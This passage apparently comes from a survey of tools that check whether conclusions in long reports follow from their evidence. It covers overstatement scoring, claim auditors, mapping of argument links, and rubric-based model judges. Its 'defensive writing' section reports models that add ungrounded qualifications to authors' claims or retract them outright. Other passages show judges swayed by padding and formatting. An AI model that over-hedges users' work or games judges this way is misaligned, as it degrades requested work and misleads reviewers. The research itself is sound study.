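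On scoring, a fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B did best, with a concordance correlation of 0.578. This measure is 1 when two sets of scores match exactly, and it falls when one set is consistently too high or too low. The same model reached 0.323 before fine-tuning, and the best models without fine-tuning reached 0.493. Fine-tuning it on text without images gave 0.529, so the charts and tables seem to have helped. The best model's scores were off by 0.15 on average, which is accurate enough to tell a 0.1 from a 0.8 but not a 0.4 from a 0.5.

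James and colleagues tested how the scores respond to wording by rewriting a claim from a published paper in several ways while keeping the evidence fixed. The claim was about embeddings, the numerical representations a model gives to pieces of text, which moved towards the origin (the zero point) during training. A version in which the authors "formally prove" that embeddings converge there scored 0.85, since the paper had experiments but no proof. A version with a "consistent inward movement" scored 0.6, and a plainer description scored 0.2. A version in which "observations suggest" that the movement is "one of several dynamics" at work scored lowest, at 0.1.

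The reference scores for the test claims are averages of the eight models' scores. The 0.578 therefore measures how well a small model predicts these averages, not how often it identifies claims that really are overstated. Leaving out any one of the eight models barely changed the averages, so no single model dominates, but all eight could share a mistake, such as treating confident wording as a fault even when the evidence supports it.

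A test in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is a real danger. One language model judged claims against a sheet listing a paper's methods and results, and two PhD students then judged 40 of the same claims from the same material. Both students agreed with the model on 9 of the 12 claims it had labelled as supported, but on none of the 12 it had labelled as overstated or contradicted. RIGOURATE's panel may well do better than one cheap model, but confirming that would require a larger set of claims that people have judged against the full papers. James and colleagues recommend treating a high score as a prompt for closer human review.

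### Correct numbers, wider claims

In *SCIENTIST CREW*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) looked for the errors that remain in AI-written papers after everything else has been verified. ScientistCrew is a team of 30 AI agents that turns the files of a finished study into a paper. One agent writes a ledger of the claims the paper may make, with the evidence and scope of each. Ordinary code recalculates every number from the raw results, and another agent, the claim auditor, compares the draft's sentences with the ledger.

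Two people audited five finished papers by hand, two from ScientistCrew and three from a single Claude Code agent. They checked 618 numbers and found one wrong, a p-value in one of the single agent's papers. Of the 179 sentences they checked, five claimed more than the study had tested. One ScientistCrew paper opened with the claim that label noise (wrong labels in training data) makes "linear classifiers" less accurate. The single agent, writing up the same experiment, claimed that label noise hurts "simple classifiers". The experiment included only one linear model, logistic regression. Another paper stated that a measure of accuracy "does not improve", although it had improved in one setting in the paper's own table.

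On the two studies that both systems wrote up, each system averaged 1.5 errors per paper, even though ScientistCrew generated about ninety times as much output as the other. Four papers are too few to show which system is better, but they suggest that checking every number does little to reduce this kind of error.

The auditor missed these sentences even though it could generally detect overstatement. In a separate test, it caught every claim that Nguyen and Bagci had deliberately widened. In the label-noise paper, it matched a sentence about "a linear classifier" to a ledger claim about logistic regression. The data supported the ledger claim, so the auditor passed the sentence despite its wider wording. When Nguyen and Bagci ran the same auditor on the finished paper without the ledger, it flagged the sentence.

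An auditor that checks sentences against a list of claims needs that list to be accurate and specific. If an entry is too broad, every sentence that repeats it will pass. If an entry is correct but doesn't record the limits of the evidence, a broader sentence on the same subject can pass too. A person reviewing the hospital report can make the same mistake by checking the recommendation on page 38 against the finding on page 15 that the software shortens waits. The recommendation fits that finding reasonably well, and the reviewer will notice the problem only by going back to the three hospitals on page 12.

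Nguyen and Bagci addressed this by having the ledger list what the study had *not* tested. Each entry pairs a broader term a writer might use ("linear classifiers") with what the study tested (logistic regression). Code then rejects any sentence that uses the broader term, unless the sentence cites other work, presents the term as a limitation, or also names what was tested. For words like "every" and "consistently", the ledger must give the number of settings where the claim holds.

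| Check | Overreaching sentences caught (of 5) | Acceptable sentences flagged (of 173) |
|---|---|---|
| Original auditor | 3 | 24 |
| Auditor with the list of limits | 4 | 21 |
| Code alone, using the same list | 2 | 12 |

Even the improved auditor had a precision of only 16%, because 21 of its 25 flags were on sentences the human raters accepted. The auditor may still be useful, since rereading 25 sentences takes far less time than rereading 178. But Nguyen and Bagci wrote the new rules after seeing which sentences the raters had marked, so the gain from three to four may not carry over to other papers. The rules also can't detect broader terms that nobody listed.

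Published error counts can also leave out overstatements. In *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rebuild 51 papers from short overviews and reported between 3 and 12 hallucinations per paper, depending on the system. They counted only major contradictions of the original paper, such as wrong numbers and invented results. They classed "overly strong generalizations" as minor and excluded them, so a low count doesn't show that a paper's conclusions fit its evidence.

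### Whether hedging makes a report better supported

An author can lower a score for overstatement by weakening every claim, and RIGOURATE's scale has no penalty for weakening them too far. Recent models sometimes do weaken claims too far. Liao and colleagues use the term "defensive writing" for cases where a model narrows or questions an author's claims without support in the material it has. They asked 12 models to revise 77 paragraphs from 20 computer-science papers that predate ChatGPT, so that each paragraph would hold up under peer review. Another model then counted the added qualifications that had no basis in the original paragraph.

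The authors' own paragraphs had 0.04 of these per 100 words. OpenAI's older GPT-4o had 0.02, GPT-5.5 had 0.29, and GPT-6 Astra had 0.94, or roughly one in every paragraph. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 stayed at 0.05, so the habit isn't common to all recent models. GPT-6 Astra's behaviour also depended heavily on the request:

| Request to GPT-6 Astra | Authors' claims softened | Authors' claims retracted |
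|---|---|---|
| Polish the paragraph | 9% | 0.2% |
| Maximise the chance of acceptance | 20% | 0.8% |
| Make it hold up under peer review | 33% | 6.0% |
| Address a reviewer's likely concerns | 33% | 9.5% |
| State each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants | 31% | 3.1% |

The last request is nearly identical to the final step of the procedure for correcting an overstatement, so a model given that step will probably add some needless hedging. The model in this experiment had only the paragraph to work from. Showing it the evidence might help, but wouldn't necessarily eliminate the problem. When GPT-6 Astra wrote discussion paragraphs from a sheet of a paper's results, every paragraph still had at least one ungrounded qualification.

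Some of the caution was justified. Two PhD students checked GPT-6 Astra's rewrites of 58 claims against the full papers. These rewrites addressed a reviewer's likely concerns. The students agreed that GPT-6 Astra had changed 48 of the claims, and both judged 28 of those changes warranted and 10 unnecessary. They also agreed that it had retracted 18 claims outright, none of which both considered supported. The added qualifications were warranted less often. The students checked 60, most of them by GPT-6 Astra, and both called 16 warranted, 3 wrong and 36 redundant, meaning that they weren't false but told a careful reader nothing new.

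AI reviewers still gave the hedged text higher scores. On a scale of 1 to 10, two models scored GPT-6 Astra's rewrites 1.22 points higher when they addressed a reviewer's concerns than when they polished the same paragraphs. When Liao and colleagues had another model delete only the ungrounded qualifications from four models' rewrites, the average score fell by 0.82 and the soundness score by 1.12. Some of that drop may be due to lost content, since the deletions removed about a fifth of the words. Four human readers found GPT-6 Astra's hedged versions harder to read than the polished ones and judged the authors less certain, but they answered every comprehension question correctly for both.

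Hedging can make a conclusion better supported by making it claim less, without adding evidence, but only if the new wording matches a real limit in the evidence. Most of the qualifications in this study matched no such limit and mainly made the text harder to fault. A reviewer can test each qualification by asking what it refers to. "Results may vary in other settings" could go into any report, whereas "all three hospitals are in large cities", if true, would let the health authority see which of its thirty hospitals the evidence doesn't cover.

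## Working through long documents

To test whether a step follows, a reviewer needs the conclusion and its premises side by side. In the hospital report, the recommendation is on page 38 and the waiting times are on page 12, so somebody has to connect the two pages before any test can begin.

### Why length hurts

Terms can change meaning between chapters. Suppose "waiting time" means the weeks between a referral and an appointment on page 12, but the minutes a patient spends in the waiting room on page 30. An argument that uses the claim on one page to support the claim on the other then fails, although each page makes sense by itself and a search for the phrase would match both.

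The same claim can also recur at different strengths, such as "may shorten waits" on page 15, "shortens waits" on page 22 and "reliably cuts waits" in the summary. Each version needs its own box on the map, because the argument goes wrong in the steps between them, and software that merges the versions will hide the error. A finding that recurs unchanged needs only one box.

A sentence can lose much of its meaning when software extracts it from a long text. *CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for contradictions in organisations' policies. It gives the example of "The supervisor shall approve all requests", which could refer to leave, overtime or procurement. The exception to a general rule is also often in the next sentence, so the rule alone can seem to contradict a passage that is consistent with it.

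*Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites psychological research in which people struggled to notice contradictions in unfamiliar texts, especially when the conflicting statements were far apart. Distance may matter less for language models. In *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025), which tests models on sets of documents, most models did as well or slightly better when the conflicting documents were far apart. They did worst on contradictions within a single document, with accuracy between 0.6% and 45.6%. The number of pairs of statements they have to compare may be a bigger problem for models than distance.

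### Counting links and chains

A report with 200 claims has 200 × 199 = 39,800 ordered pairs of claims. If the argument forms a tree, in which every claim except the main conclusion supports exactly one other, only 199 of those pairs are real links. Software that wrongly links 1% of the remaining pairs adds about 400 false links. Even if it finds every real link, two-thirds of the links it reports are wrong.

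The ratio of false links to real ones rises as the report gets longer. A report with 400 claims has twice as many real links but four times as many pairs, so the same 1% rate gives about 1,600 false links, or four for every real one. A 1% rate is optimistic, because Cakar and Kristensson's classifier wrongly linked about 19% of unrelated pairs.

The longer a chain of argument is, the more likely software is to miss at least one link. If it recovers each link with probability 0.8, independently of the others, it recovers all of a five-link chain with probability $0.8^5 \approx 0.33$. In the other two-thirds of cases, the map has a gap somewhere between the evidence and the recommendation. To recover 90% of five-link chains in full, the software would have to recover about 98% of links.

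Errors are unlikely to be independent or equally common everywhere. Suppose four links in the chain are within a chapter and the software recovers each with probability 0.9, but the fifth crosses chapters and has a probability of only 0.3. The average is 0.78, almost the same as before, but the software now recovers the whole chain only about 20% of the time. The average score for links can therefore be fairly high even when the software fails to recover most of the report's main lines of argument in full.

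Long chains of reasoning seem to be hard for models even without the mapping step. *Not Search, But Scan* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gave models whole scientific papers and asked them to find errors without hinting where to look. The best models scored steadily lower on errors that took more reasoning steps to establish. The number of places the evidence came from had a weaker and less consistent effect.

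### Ways to divide the work

The simplest method is to give a model the whole report and ask for every fault in one pass, but the model may not work through all of the text. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, had a model judge look for contradictions in AI-written stories. They extended the benchmark from *Lost in Stories* (2026), which was designed for stories of up to about 10,000 words. The judge reported an average of 3.7 contradictions in stories of 20,000 words, 6.8 at 50,000 and 9.3 at 100,000. If contradictions had kept pace with length, the longest stories should have had about 18. Nobody knew the true number, so the longer stories might have had fewer contradictions per page, but Wan and Chen's explanation that the judge can't list them all seems more likely.

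To fix this, they had the judge report only contradictions that surface in roughly the last 10,000 words, while using everything earlier as evidence. A reviewer could do the same for each chapter of a report in turn. Tan and colleagues instead delete the sentences the model has flagged and run the same prompt again, repeating until the model finds nothing more. A final prompt then filters the full list of flagged sentences. This improved how well two older models located the contradictory sentences, but the documents averaged only 37.5 sentences.

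Checking a whole document in one pass can also produce many false findings. When Sami and colleagues gave two models one policy at a time and asked for all its internal contradictions, the models found more than 90% of them, but fewer than 14% of the contradictions they reported were correct. Length can't be the main reason for the false findings, because the policies in one of the two collections averaged only about 18 clauses.

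A second approach is to map each section separately and join the maps later. Suppose the 200 claims fall into ten sections of 20, each with its own small tree. That leaves 3,800 pairs to compare, and the 1% error rate gives about 36 false links instead of 400. The separate maps miss only the nine real links between sections, but every argument that runs through several sections depends on those links. Comparing just the ten section conclusions to join the maps would add only 90 pairs. This would probably connect the finding that the software shortens waits to the recommendation, but it would not compare the recommendation with the detail that the data came from three hospitals.

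Collecting claims section by section is much easier than linking them. In *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction*, Verma, Lüking and colleagues (2026) had three models examine sentences from 50 full papers on sentiment analysis, each with its section and a short profile of the paper as context. A majority vote of the models identified claims with an F1 of 86.4 on 294 human-labelled sentences. The method is designed to avoid long-distance links, so it can give a reviewer a list of claims but not the argument that connects them.

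Retrieval uses search software to fetch the passages most likely to bear on a single claim, which keeps each prompt short. James and colleagues kept the text in each RIGOURATE annotation prompt below about 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words) because earlier work had found that models get worse at picking out evidence as the text grows. But if the search misses a passage, later steps can't recover it.

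Sami and colleagues reduced this loss in two ways. First, they had a model add a sentence of context to each clause before indexing it. This raised the share of planted contradictions with a correct match in the top 20 results from 74% to 98% on a university's regulations, but only from 80% to 81% on a local government's policies. Second, they had the model write an imaginary clause that contradicted the original, and then favoured real clauses that resembled it. On the local government's policies, this helped more than adding context, raising the share to 88%.

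Next, a fast model screened about 31,000 candidate pairs from the local government's policies, and a stronger model reread each remaining pair with five clauses of context on either side. With GPT-5.1 as the stronger model, the added context cut false positives from 29 to 5, but it also reduced correct detections from 81 to 76 of the 100 planted contradictions. The rereading models caught 82% to 94% of the contradictions within a document but only 55% to 59% of those between documents.

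Finding support is probably harder than finding contradictions, because contradictory statements usually share a subject. The extra nurses at the three hospitals matter when judging whether the software shortened waits, yet a passage about recruitment may never mention software or waiting. A search engine also returns its best matches even when the report contains no support. In the test by Li and colleagues, no search method got half of the relevant material into its top five results. The model they used for the text version scored 17.4 out of 100 with the whole paper, 16.7 with the best search method, and only 24.5 when given exactly the right material, so finding the passages was only part of the difficulty.

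A reviewer can have a model reread the whole text once for each claim instead of searching it. Javaji, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Validate Science?*, tried this on research papers of up to 20 pages. Claude 3.5 linked 639 pairs of claims and evidence this way, compared with 174 when it handled all the claims together in three passes. Recall rose, but so did the number of doubtful links. Across all the methods, no model's best result for finding evidence had a precision above 42%. The reference answers were themselves uncertain, since annotators of the same papers agreed much less on what counted as evidence (kappa 0.30) than on what counted as a claim (0.66).

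A running summary lets software read a report in order while carrying forward information from earlier pages. However, the software must select what to keep before reading the later pages that may depend on it. The number of hospitals on page 12 may look like a minor detail, but if the summary drops it, the software can't use it to check page 38. In programs that use summaries to write novels, Wan and Chen found that details disappear before they are needed in a later chapter, and that exact facts can change as the model rewrites the summary.

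Instead of a running summary, a model can keep a structured record and update its entries one by one. When the model is writing a story, the record also lists what the story still has to deliver, such as the answer to a mystery. In one model's 10,000-word stories, there were 6.4 contradictions per 10,000 words with the record and 9.2 with a running summary, but another model did slightly worse with the record (6.8 against 6.7). A reviewer could keep a similar record of each claim's exact wording and page number, along with any promises to justify something later, such as "chapter 6 explains the growth rate".

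The remaining approach is to trace back only from the main conclusions, as a careful human reviewer does and as Pirozelli and colleagues' pipeline does on short texts. This saves a lot of work, but only if a reviewer checks each link before following it. At a false-link rate of 1%, comparing one claim with the other 199 adds about two false supports. Each of those adds two more, so an unchecked search soon spreads across the whole report. If the recommendation really rests on 20 claims and the reviewer rejects false links as they appear, the reviewer has about 60 proposed links to judge, instead of nearly 600 for the full map.

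Tracing back from the main conclusions misses every claim they don't depend on, including unsupported claims that a reader might quote. It can also miss a result that counts against a recommendation if the author never connected the two. For a forty-page report, it seems best to trace back from the recommendations and then read the whole text once more, looking only for evidence against the claims on the map.

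### A test of passage-by-passage review

*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tests several programs that review research papers, including the open-source OpenAIReview, which keeps a running summary as it reads closely. It splits a paper into passages of up to about 8,000 characters, or roughly 1,300 words. A model checks each passage for problems such as overstated claims and skipped steps, using the summary, the five previous passages and the next two as context. The model then updates the summary in response to a separate prompt, and a final prompt has it merge duplicate comments.

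The model has instructions to keep definitions, equations, assumptions and key claims in the summary, but to leave out experimental results and proof details. For the hospital report, the summary might therefore include the claim that the software shortens waits but omit the figures that support it. The five previous passages wouldn't supply those figures either, because they go back only about 13 pages from page 38.

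To measure recall, Nguyen and colleagues planted 3,365 errors in 74 papers from eight subjects: mathematics, applied statistics, econometrics, genomics, experimental high-energy physics, the physics of atoms and clusters, machine learning and computational complexity. One model wrote the errors, and another filtered out those that looked like typos or weren't wrong. One of the researchers checked 40 of the remaining errors and judged 33 valid, 2 invalid and 5 ambiguous. A program was credited with catching an error only if it quoted the altered passage and a model judged that it had explained the right problem.

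The main results come from 24 of the papers, three from each class. The table compares OpenAIReview with a single prompt that asks for a review of the whole paper. Both used GPT-5.5.

| Planted error | Example | Recall, single prompt (%) | Recall, OpenAIReview (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental design or analysis | Calling a p-value of 0.20 strong evidence | 67.0 | 85.2 |
| False claim | Dropping a condition that a theorem needs | 67.0 | 83.3 |
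| Faulty reasoning | Assuming what the proof is meant to show | 60.0 | 70.0 |
| Local change to the mathematics | Turning a plus into a minus | 45.8 | 47.3 |
| All errors | | 59.8 | 71.6 |

Faulty reasoning is the category closest to an unsupported conclusion, but it has the weakest data. Nguyen and colleagues planted these errors only in proofs, which limits them to the mathematics and computational complexity papers. All the programs' scores in this category are multiples of ten, which suggests that the 24 papers contained very few such errors. If there were ten, the rise from 60% to 70% means one more error was found.

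In the same study, recall of reasoning errors, pooled across four cheaper models and all 74 papers, was 38.1% with a single prompt and 54.4% with OpenAIReview. The introduction gives a rise from 36.8% to 68.4% for reasoning errors but doesn't name a model. These figures match neither the GPT-5.5 results nor the pooled ones, so it is safer not to rely on them.

Nguyen and colleagues credit the running summary for the larger gains on errors in prose. But OpenAIReview also prompts the model separately for each passage, which may explain much of the gain. In a paper of 8,000 words, the neighbouring passages already include most of the text, leaving little for the summary to add. The program also makes more comments. In another part of the study, GPT-5.5 made about 22 comments on each weaker paper with OpenAIReview and 7 with the single prompt. On the mathematics papers, the single prompt did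 better, with a recall of 79.3% against 62.1%. Three papers are too few to establish a pattern, but one would expect this result if the summary leaves out details that a proof depends on.

Different models caught different errors, so pooling the findings of all six models that ran OpenAIReview raised recall to 83.3%. However, pooling also combines their false alarms, and the benchmark didn't measure precision. A comment on an unaltered passage might be a false alarm or identify a real flaw in the original paper.

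Another program, coarse, assigns agents to separate sections and one more to the whole paper. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it caught 20.7% of the planted errors, compared with 31.0% for a single prompt and 55.8% for OpenAIReview. But coarse reports only its few most important findings, so it can't catch a long list of errors, and this result isn't a fair test of dividing a paper by section.

OpenAIReview's recall of 71.6% was measured on planted errors, which are altered statements with a definite place in the text. The figure may not apply to unsupported conclusions in a policy report, because a conclusion can be unsupported when something is missing. AI reviewers also raised fewer concerns than human reviewers about the paper as a whole. On real conference papers, human reviewers wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those about matters such as novelty.

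### What users thought of the comments

Nguyen and colleagues also put OpenAIReview on a public website, running on Claude Opus 4.6, a model they hadn't included in the benchmark. They analysed 1,360 reviews of 1,100 papers, with about 20 comments per review. Users gave 407 upvotes and 283 downvotes, a ratio of 1.44. The ratio is weak evidence of precision, because only 2.5% of the comments received a vote, and users may be more likely to vote on comments that are especially useful or annoying.

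A model sorted the downvoted comments by the likely reason for the downvote. It classed 38.5% as false positives, 17.3% as nitpicks, and 15.2% as requests for details that the paper could reasonably leave out. In 22.3% of cases, the comment was correct and the user seems to have dismissed it anyway. One user cast 41 of the 283 downvotes, but false positives were still the largest group without those 41.

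Users could also mark a comment as resolved. They did this for 41% of the downvoted comments but only 24% of the upvoted ones, so they often seem to have used it to dismiss comments they didn't like. Measuring such a tool by how many comments authors resolve would probably count some dismissed comments as successes.

### How long the tested documents were

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have tested parts of this work on documents of very different lengths:

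| Study | Documents | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | 37.5 sentences on average | Finding contradictions |
| Javaji and colleagues | Research papers of up to 20 pages | Linking claims to evidence |
| Verma and colleagues | 50 full papers, about 180 sentences each | Finding claims, without links |
| Li and colleagues | 715 scientific papers | Finding errors, including faulty conclusions |
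| Sami and colleagues | Collections of policies, one with 1,755 clauses | Finding contradictions |
| Wan and Chen | Stories of 10,000 to 100,000 words | Finding contradictions |

The stories are book-length, but they have plots instead of arguments, and no one has a full list of their contradictions. Sami and colleagues also ran their system on 750 pages of United States defence personnel policy. It found two genuine conflicts, one over whether military spouses or people on a re-employment list have priority for a job, but nobody knows how many others it missed.

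No published study seems to have tested how much of the argument software can recover from a 50-page report or a non-fiction book, or how many unsupported conclusions it can find there. The closest test of linking claims to evidence used documents of up to 20 pages and models that are now well out of date. Current models may do much better.

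## Asking a language model to grade a report's reasoning

A reviewer can skip the map and give a language model the whole report with a rubric for grading its reasoning. This is fast and cheap. In *DEER*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) spent between 50 cents and a dollar per report on model grading, while Zhao and colleagues paid human annotators about $28 per pair of reports compared. But a model judge usually returns a score or a preference with a short explanation, so it can be hard to tell which step of the argument failed, or whether the grade reflects the reasoning at all.

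### ReportLogic's rubrics

Zhao and colleagues count a report's logic as good if a reader can trace, understand and verify its analysis. Their benchmark, ReportLogic, has one layer for each of these criteria, with eight dimensions across the three layers. The last layer, which covers verification, draws on Toulmin's model. The final column of the table gives the agreement between human experts, discussed below.

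| Layer | Dimension | What the judge looks for | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-Logic (trace) | Task alignment and claim clarity | A clear position that answers the query | 0.71 |
| | Global coherence | Sections that each contribute to the argument | 0.72 |
| | Internal consistency | Definitions, premises and figures that fit together | 0.42 |
| Expositional-Logic (understand) | Concept introduction and transition | Ideas and assumptions introduced before use | 0.76 |
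| | Local coherence | Neighbouring passages connected by reasoning | 0.68 |
| Structural-Logic (verify) | Evidence sufficiency and relevance | Specific evidence for the major claims | 0.78 |
| | Warrants and causal reasoning | Explicit steps from evidence to conclusion | 0.73 |
| | Qualifiers and counterpoints | Limits, uncertainty and alternatives | 0.74 |

Only the last three dimensions and internal consistency directly concern whether conclusions are supported, so a report could win the overall comparison mainly because its sections are in a sensible order.

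One losing report was internally inconsistent. It divided Chinese households into nine classes and put 1%, 10% and 45% of them in the second, third and fourth. It put about 80 million households in the fifth, or 25% by its own totals, and another 25% in the last four combined. These shares add up to 106% before counting the richest class. Another report, on the market for devices that break open cells, failed on warrants. It repeatedly said that growth in the biomedical industry had driven demand, but never explained which laboratory work had grown or why that work would need more of these devices.

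General definitions like those in the table leave a judge to decide how much evidence is enough for a particular question. Zhao and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a new rubric for every pair of reports. For each dimension, the model read the query and both reports, then wrote a question for comparing them, pointers to the relevant passages, and examples of good and bad answers. Three trained experts independently compared the reports using this rubric, and the majority decided the label. The experts could reject a badly written rubric and have the model write another.

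Three experts compared reports under each of three conditions to test whether the rubrics helped. Their kappa on the overall preference was 0.37 with no rubric, 0.67 with the general definitions and 0.71 with the specific rubrics, so the general definitions alone produced most of the gain. Raw agreement rose less, from 70% to 82%. The kappa formula implies that agreement expected by chance fell from about 53% to 37%, so part of the rise in kappa came from the experts spreading their labels more evenly. The specific rubrics also pointed all three experts to the same passages, which would make them agree more even if Claude had overlooked the worst fault in the report.

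Agreement was by far the lowest for internal consistency, at 0.42 even with a specific rubric. This may be because the experts had to notice conflicts between distant passages. Agreement on evidence was high, at 0.78, even though sufficiency has no agreed definition. It is easier to say which of two reports has better evidence than whether either has enough.

### LogicJudge

Zhao and colleagues also trained their own judge, LogicJudge, without the human labels. Three models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) compared pairs of reports. The researchers kept a pair only if all three models preferred the same report, and still did when the order of the reports was swapped. That left 29,712 pairs for training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, to reproduce the other models' comments on each dimension and their final verdict. They then used reinforcement learning,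 which gave the model 1 point for a correct verdict, −0.5 for a wrong one and −1 for output in the wrong format. This last stage rewarded only the overall verdict, so the model could get the full point while giving bad reasons.

A judge counted as correct only if it chose the experts' preferred report in both presentation orders. A judge that picked at random each time would score about 25%. The table gives the percentage correct for LogicJudge and some other judges.

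| Judge | Deep-research benchmarks (102 pairs) | Zhihu, a Chinese question site (1,170 pairs) | Quora (300 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogicJudge | 74.5 | 75.0 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 73.5 | 71.7 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6 | 74.0 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5 | 62.8 | 71.6 | 70.3 |
| Majority vote of o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.7 | 73.6 | 71.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.1 | 56.7 | 51.7 |

LogicJudge scored highest on all three sets, but beat the best rival on each by only one or two points. On the benchmark set, its lead over Qwen3-Max was a single pair. Its consistency is a more useful advantage. It did about equally well on all three sets, whereas GPT-4.1 scored 71% on Zhihu and 34% on Quora.

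Newer models and longer reasoning didn't reliably help. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with the experts less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro on every set, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42% on Zhihu in "thinking" mode and 74% without it. All of these models are at least a year old, so these scores are weak evidence of how well the strongest current models would do.

### Preferences, scores and single conclusions

Even a perfect score on this test would not show that a judge can tell whether a given conclusion is supported. Suppose two reports both recommend the scheduling software for all thirty hospitals based on evidence from three, but one explains its reasoning more clearly. The experts and the judge could rightly agree that this report is better, even though the recommendation is unsupported in both. LogicJudge can mark both reports as bad on a dimension, which is more informative, but the published accuracy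 figures cover only the overall preference.

Some systems give each report its own score instead. Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, had a model grade reports from 0 to 4 on comprehensiveness, coherence, clarity, insight and overall quality. Across 120 reports, the model's grades differed from the mean of three experts' grades by an average of 0.72 points. That is a large error for judging a single report, since the average overall grades of four commercial systems ranged only from 2.93 to 3.54. The researchers had also adjusted the prompts to match the experts on those same reports, so the error on new reports may be larger. None of the five grades specifically measures whether a report's conclusions follow from its evidence.

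A more direct test is to damage a report and see whether its score falls. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) had a model plant one fault in a passage of a research agent's report and leave the rest unchanged. Two annotators checked that the fault was present in the altered version and absent from the original. Fourteen models then scored the two versions separately, across 200 pairs in total. The best, GPT-5.3-Codex, scored the original higher in only 47.5% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 35%.

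Ties count as misses, so GPT-5.3-Codex didn't necessarily prefer the damaged version in the other 52.5% of cases. But a judge that gives both versions the same score has still missed the fault, and someone reviewing a single report has no sound version to compare it with. Rubrics helped somewhat. In a test of four of the models on whole reports, adding a rubric raised GPT-5.4 from 32% to 38% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 12.5% to 32.5%. Scoring smaller passages with the rubric raised both above 55%. The planted faults included irrelevant material and poor expression as well as problems with evidence, so none of these figures shows how often a model detects unsupported conclusions.

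### What sways a judge

Zhao and colleagues tested judges' robustness by asking them to compare each of 300 reports with an altered version. Some alterations damaged one dimension, for example by removing a warrant, and the judge failed if it preferred the damaged version or called a tie. Others changed only the presentation, and the judge failed if it preferred the altered version. Two annotators screened the alterations to make sure each one changed only what it was meant to.

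Length swayed the judges most consistently. They tended to prefer a version padded with repetition that added no information. Adding headings and signposts, or relabelling existing statements as "evidence", also swayed some judges. Padding affected even LogicJudge, which resisted most of the other alterations. Zhao and colleagues suggest that when two reports are otherwise equal, restating a point makes its support look easier to follow.

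OpenAI's o3 was weak at detecting missing warrants and gaps between neighbouring sentences. Zhao and colleagues think it fills in the missing step itself and then judges the repaired argument. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits the results. If it's right, a model that is better at working out what an author might have meant may be less likely to notice that the author never said it, which would be a serious problem in a reviewer. Asking the model to quote the sentence that justifies each step would at least separate the report's reasoning from its own.

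When o3 did mark a report down, it usually lowered only the mark for the damaged dimension. Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3 often lowered their marks for undamaged dimensions as well, so a low mark for warrants from either model may only reflect a flaw elsewhere in the report.

Model judges have other biases that matter for long reports. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) lists earlier findings that they favour text from their own family of models, appeals to authority, attractive formatting, and eloquent answers over more accurate ones. The evidence on hedging is mixed. One study on that list found that model judges penalise expressions of uncertainty and people don't, but the AI reviewers in Liao and colleagues' experiment gave hedged paragraphs higher scores. In ReportLogic, stronger hedging had the weakest effect of the five changes in presentation. Whether hedging raises or lowers a score probably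 depends on the model and on what the prompt asks it to reward.

Running the same judge again doesn't reveal these problems. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) collected 541,000 judgments from 21 models and found that judges with very repeatable verdicts often had a severe position bias, favouring a text because of where it appeared in the prompt. A judge that always chose the first report would be perfectly repeatable. Swapping the order of the reports exposes this bias, but not a preference for the longer report.

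### Questions prepared in advance

DREAM, an evaluation system by Ben Avraham and colleagues, uses an AI agent that can search the web. Before seeing any report, the agent researches the query and writes difficult questions that a good report's reasoning should withstand. For each question, it also writes a plan for extracting the relevant chain of reasoning from the report, finding outside evidence and comparing the two. An agent then carries out the plan on each report, starting from 10 points and deducting points for logical gaps, unsupported inferences and counter-evidence that the report ignores.

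To test this, Ben Avraham and colleagues chose ten queries, such as how a 10% price cut would affect an online shop's sales next month. For each query, an AI research agent produced two reports from the same sources. One was soundly reasoned, while the other read just as well but contained deliberate flaws, including circular arguments, unsupported causal claims, false equivalences and cherry-picked evidence.

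DREAM's reasoning score was about 40% lower on average for the flawed reports. RACE, the metric used by the DeepResearch Bench benchmark, was only about 9% lower. RACE grades a report against a reference report and also covers matters such as readability, so reasoning flaws can be expected to affect it less. But it also gave several flawed reports higher scores than their sound counterparts, which makes it unsuitable for finding bad reasoning.

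Ten pairs is a very small sample. The flawed reports also seem to have been flawed throughout, so the 40% fall doesn't show that DREAM would detect one unsupported recommendation in an otherwise careful report. Human raters gave the questions and plans an average score of 0.93 out of 1, compared with 0.70 for questions that a model wrote in a single step without searching. But they didn't rate the verdicts that the agent reached using those questions.

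The web search lets DREAM look for counter-evidence that the report omitted, such as a hospital where waits rose despite the scheduling software. But if the agent finds good outside evidence that the software works, it may give the report credit for a conclusion that the report itself doesn't support. To judge support and truth separately, a reviewer would have to ask first for a verdict on support without the search results, and then for one on truth with them.

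### What an expert adds

DEER uses the same rubric for every report, unlike ReportLogic, which uses custom rubrics. Han and colleagues drew on 80 professional and academic standards to write 101 rubric items, and a model judge scores each report on them from 1 to 10. The items fall under seven dimensions. Analytical soundness is closest to good reasoning, and the others are request fulfilment, structural coherence, format and style, ethics, and two on the quality and quantity of outside information. For each of the 50 tasks, an expert in the field also wrote guidance listing what an adequate report should contain.

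The researchers then collected two expert ratings for each of 45 reports and compared them with scores from five model judges, adding one part of the method at a time.

| What the judge had | Correlation with experts | Agreement with experts on which report is better (%) | Agreement among the five judges (alpha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request for an overall grade | 0.63 | 68 | 0.46 |
| Plus the main dimensions | 0.66 | 77 | 0.32 |
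| Plus the 101 rubric items | 0.64 | 76 | 0.33 |
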